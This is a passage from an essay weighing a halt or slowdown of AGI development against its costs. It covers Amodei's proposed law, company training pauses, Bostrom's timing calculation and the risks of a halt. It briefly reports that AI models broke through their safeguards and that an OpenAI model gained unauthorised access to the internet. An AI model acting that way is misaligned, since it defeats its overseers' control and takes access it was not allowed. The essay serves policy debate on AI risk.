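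Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, introducing a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) says they acted after AI models from several companies had broken through their safeguards. That partly supports the prediction that governments would wait for an incident, though these incidents were far smaller than the September 11 attacks. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged companies to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

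### Slowing down without stopping

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law to slow AI development but repeated that stopping or pausing it would be "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

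He is right that we shouldn't treat the chance as fixed, but this doesn't favour building AGI over halting it, because if people's choices can change *a*, they can also change *b*.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five parts of the proposed law:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training, using or releasing a new frontier model.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.
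- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- After a large advance in capability, a company would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor.
- Models above a given level of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement. It would limit a company to about four to six such advances a year, however quickly its AI could work. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit group, told reporters that this was still too fast and that progress could accelerate dramatically within the rules. Common Dreams also reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can tell which models will become dangerous. If they can't,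 an approval system might give companies official backing to carry on.

Anthropic had already acted on part of the plan. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also began testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Six weeks is about 1% of a decade, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called it "very substantial" in an industry where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had paused most training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI described the pause as harmful to its competitive position.

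These pauses show that companies can stop training for a while, even in a race. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for years, or that governments would force it to. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, doubts that Anthropic will fight for Amodei's plan. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

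Amodei's plan also weakens his claim that a halt is infeasible, because both would require much of the same enforcement. Inspectors inside companies could check that a banned training run wasn't happening, and officials who can stop one dangerous model could be given the power to stop them all. He also supports closer tracking of AI chips sold abroad, which would help enforce a treaty. His law would therefore provide part of the "off switch" that MIRI wants. But it wouldn't bind China, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies.

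The Business Times reported that by the end of November, large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made AI safety laws more likely. The confident claim that a slowdown or short pause "isn't going to happen" has become harder to defend, though it is still a reasonable prediction about a lasting worldwide halt.

### What a halt could cost

The survival model leaves out the good that AGI might do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If aligned AGI could have saved all of them, and *a* is 5%, each year of delay loses 3 million lives in expectation, and *a* would have to rise by 0.04 percentage points to make up for that. If *a* is 85%, the expected loss is 51 million lives and the required rise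 is 0.64 percentage points. The lower someone's estimate of *a*, the slower alignment research can progress and still justify a delay.

Nick Bostrom takes this further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of catastrophe was above 97%.

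On this reckoning, even an *a* of 5% favours building AGI over never building it, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years. But waiting could be better than building it now. If ten years of research would raise *a* from 5% to 10%, waiting would nearly double the expected years of life, even after allowing for the people who died in the meantime. Bostrom concludes that in many cases the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

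Bostrom's calculation is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it depends on adding up years of life across people with very different interests. Someone with five years left would gain from the gamble even if *a* were only 0.4%, while a child has far more to lose. Many older people would refuse to risk their grandchildren's lives for a chance at a longer life of their own. The calculation also excludes future generations, and in 2003 Bostrom would have accepted very long delays for their sake.

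People might also get many of the benefits without AGI. Aguirre has proposed building systems with at most two of three properties: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in its field but neither general nor autonomous. Nobody knows how many cures such systems could find, but a ban on AGI needn't stop all medical progress from AI.

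If chips and algorithms keep improving during a halt, the first company to resume training could also make a sudden leap in capability, and researchers would have less chance to learn from the stages in between. If chips became twice as good every two years, they would be 32 times better after a ten-year ban on large training runs. Yudkowsky's falling limit on computing power is meant to prevent such a leap, but it would have to stay in place despite pressure from everyone who wanted to use the better chips. Limiting chips can also encourage researchers to find more efficient algorithms, which are harder for inspectors to detect than chips.

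Shah worries that restrictions would mostly affect careful companies, since others could deny that they were building AGI. If a rule cut *b* from 70% to 69% but lowered *a* from 5% to 3% by shifting the work towards careless builders, the chance of survival would fall from 33.5% to 33.1%. This is a good argument against rules that apply only to companies that admit to building AGI, but not against a limit on computing power that applies to everyone.

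A halt could also concentrate power. If it exempted armies or intelligence agencies, a few governments might become the only organisations able to build AGI. Strict enforcement would give officials wide powers to inspect computers, and they could use those powers for other purposes. The risk grows as AGI becomes easier to build. While dangerous training still needs enormous facilities, inspectors could watch just a few hundred large data centres, but later they might have to watch people's homes too. This favours starting controls early.

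A short pause carries a different political risk. If nothing bad happens and researchers make no visible progress, the public may ignore the next warning. Some people who fear AGI would therefore delay a pause until systems are closer to being dangerous, when researchers could learn more from them. But companies would have more money at stake by then, and anyone who broke the pause agreement would have less work left to reach AGI.

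### Research during a halt

Supporters of a halt disagree about what alignment researchers should do in the meantime. MIRI planned to continue some alignment research in 2024 and hoped that a halt would give the field more time. It doesn't want a permanent halt and says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer people to become smarter before they attempt alignment again, perhaps by running human minds on computers. Readers objected that this technology seems many decades away, and that a person with superhuman powers might also destroy humanity, if only by accident.

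Ellen and Landry don't think more time would help alignment research. They want researchers to study the limits of control instead, and to stop giving companies a reason to continue building AGI. But someone who gives alignment even a modest chance of success has good reason to want the research to continue during a halt, provided it doesn't help anyone build AGI. If some of the research did advance AI capabilities, it would do less harm than it would without a halt, because companies couldn't legally use it to train a more powerful system.

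Amodei opposes a halt, but his view of current models offers some support for doing research without building more powerful ones. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, according to The Indian Express. If so, researchers could work for years without anyone training a more powerful model. Anthropic continued small-scale research during its own delay. Mynavi News reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

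Research on existing models may eventually stop being enough, and a halt cannot remove the danger of the first critical try. Someone would have to decide when the evidence from weaker systems was good enough to justify building a stronger one.
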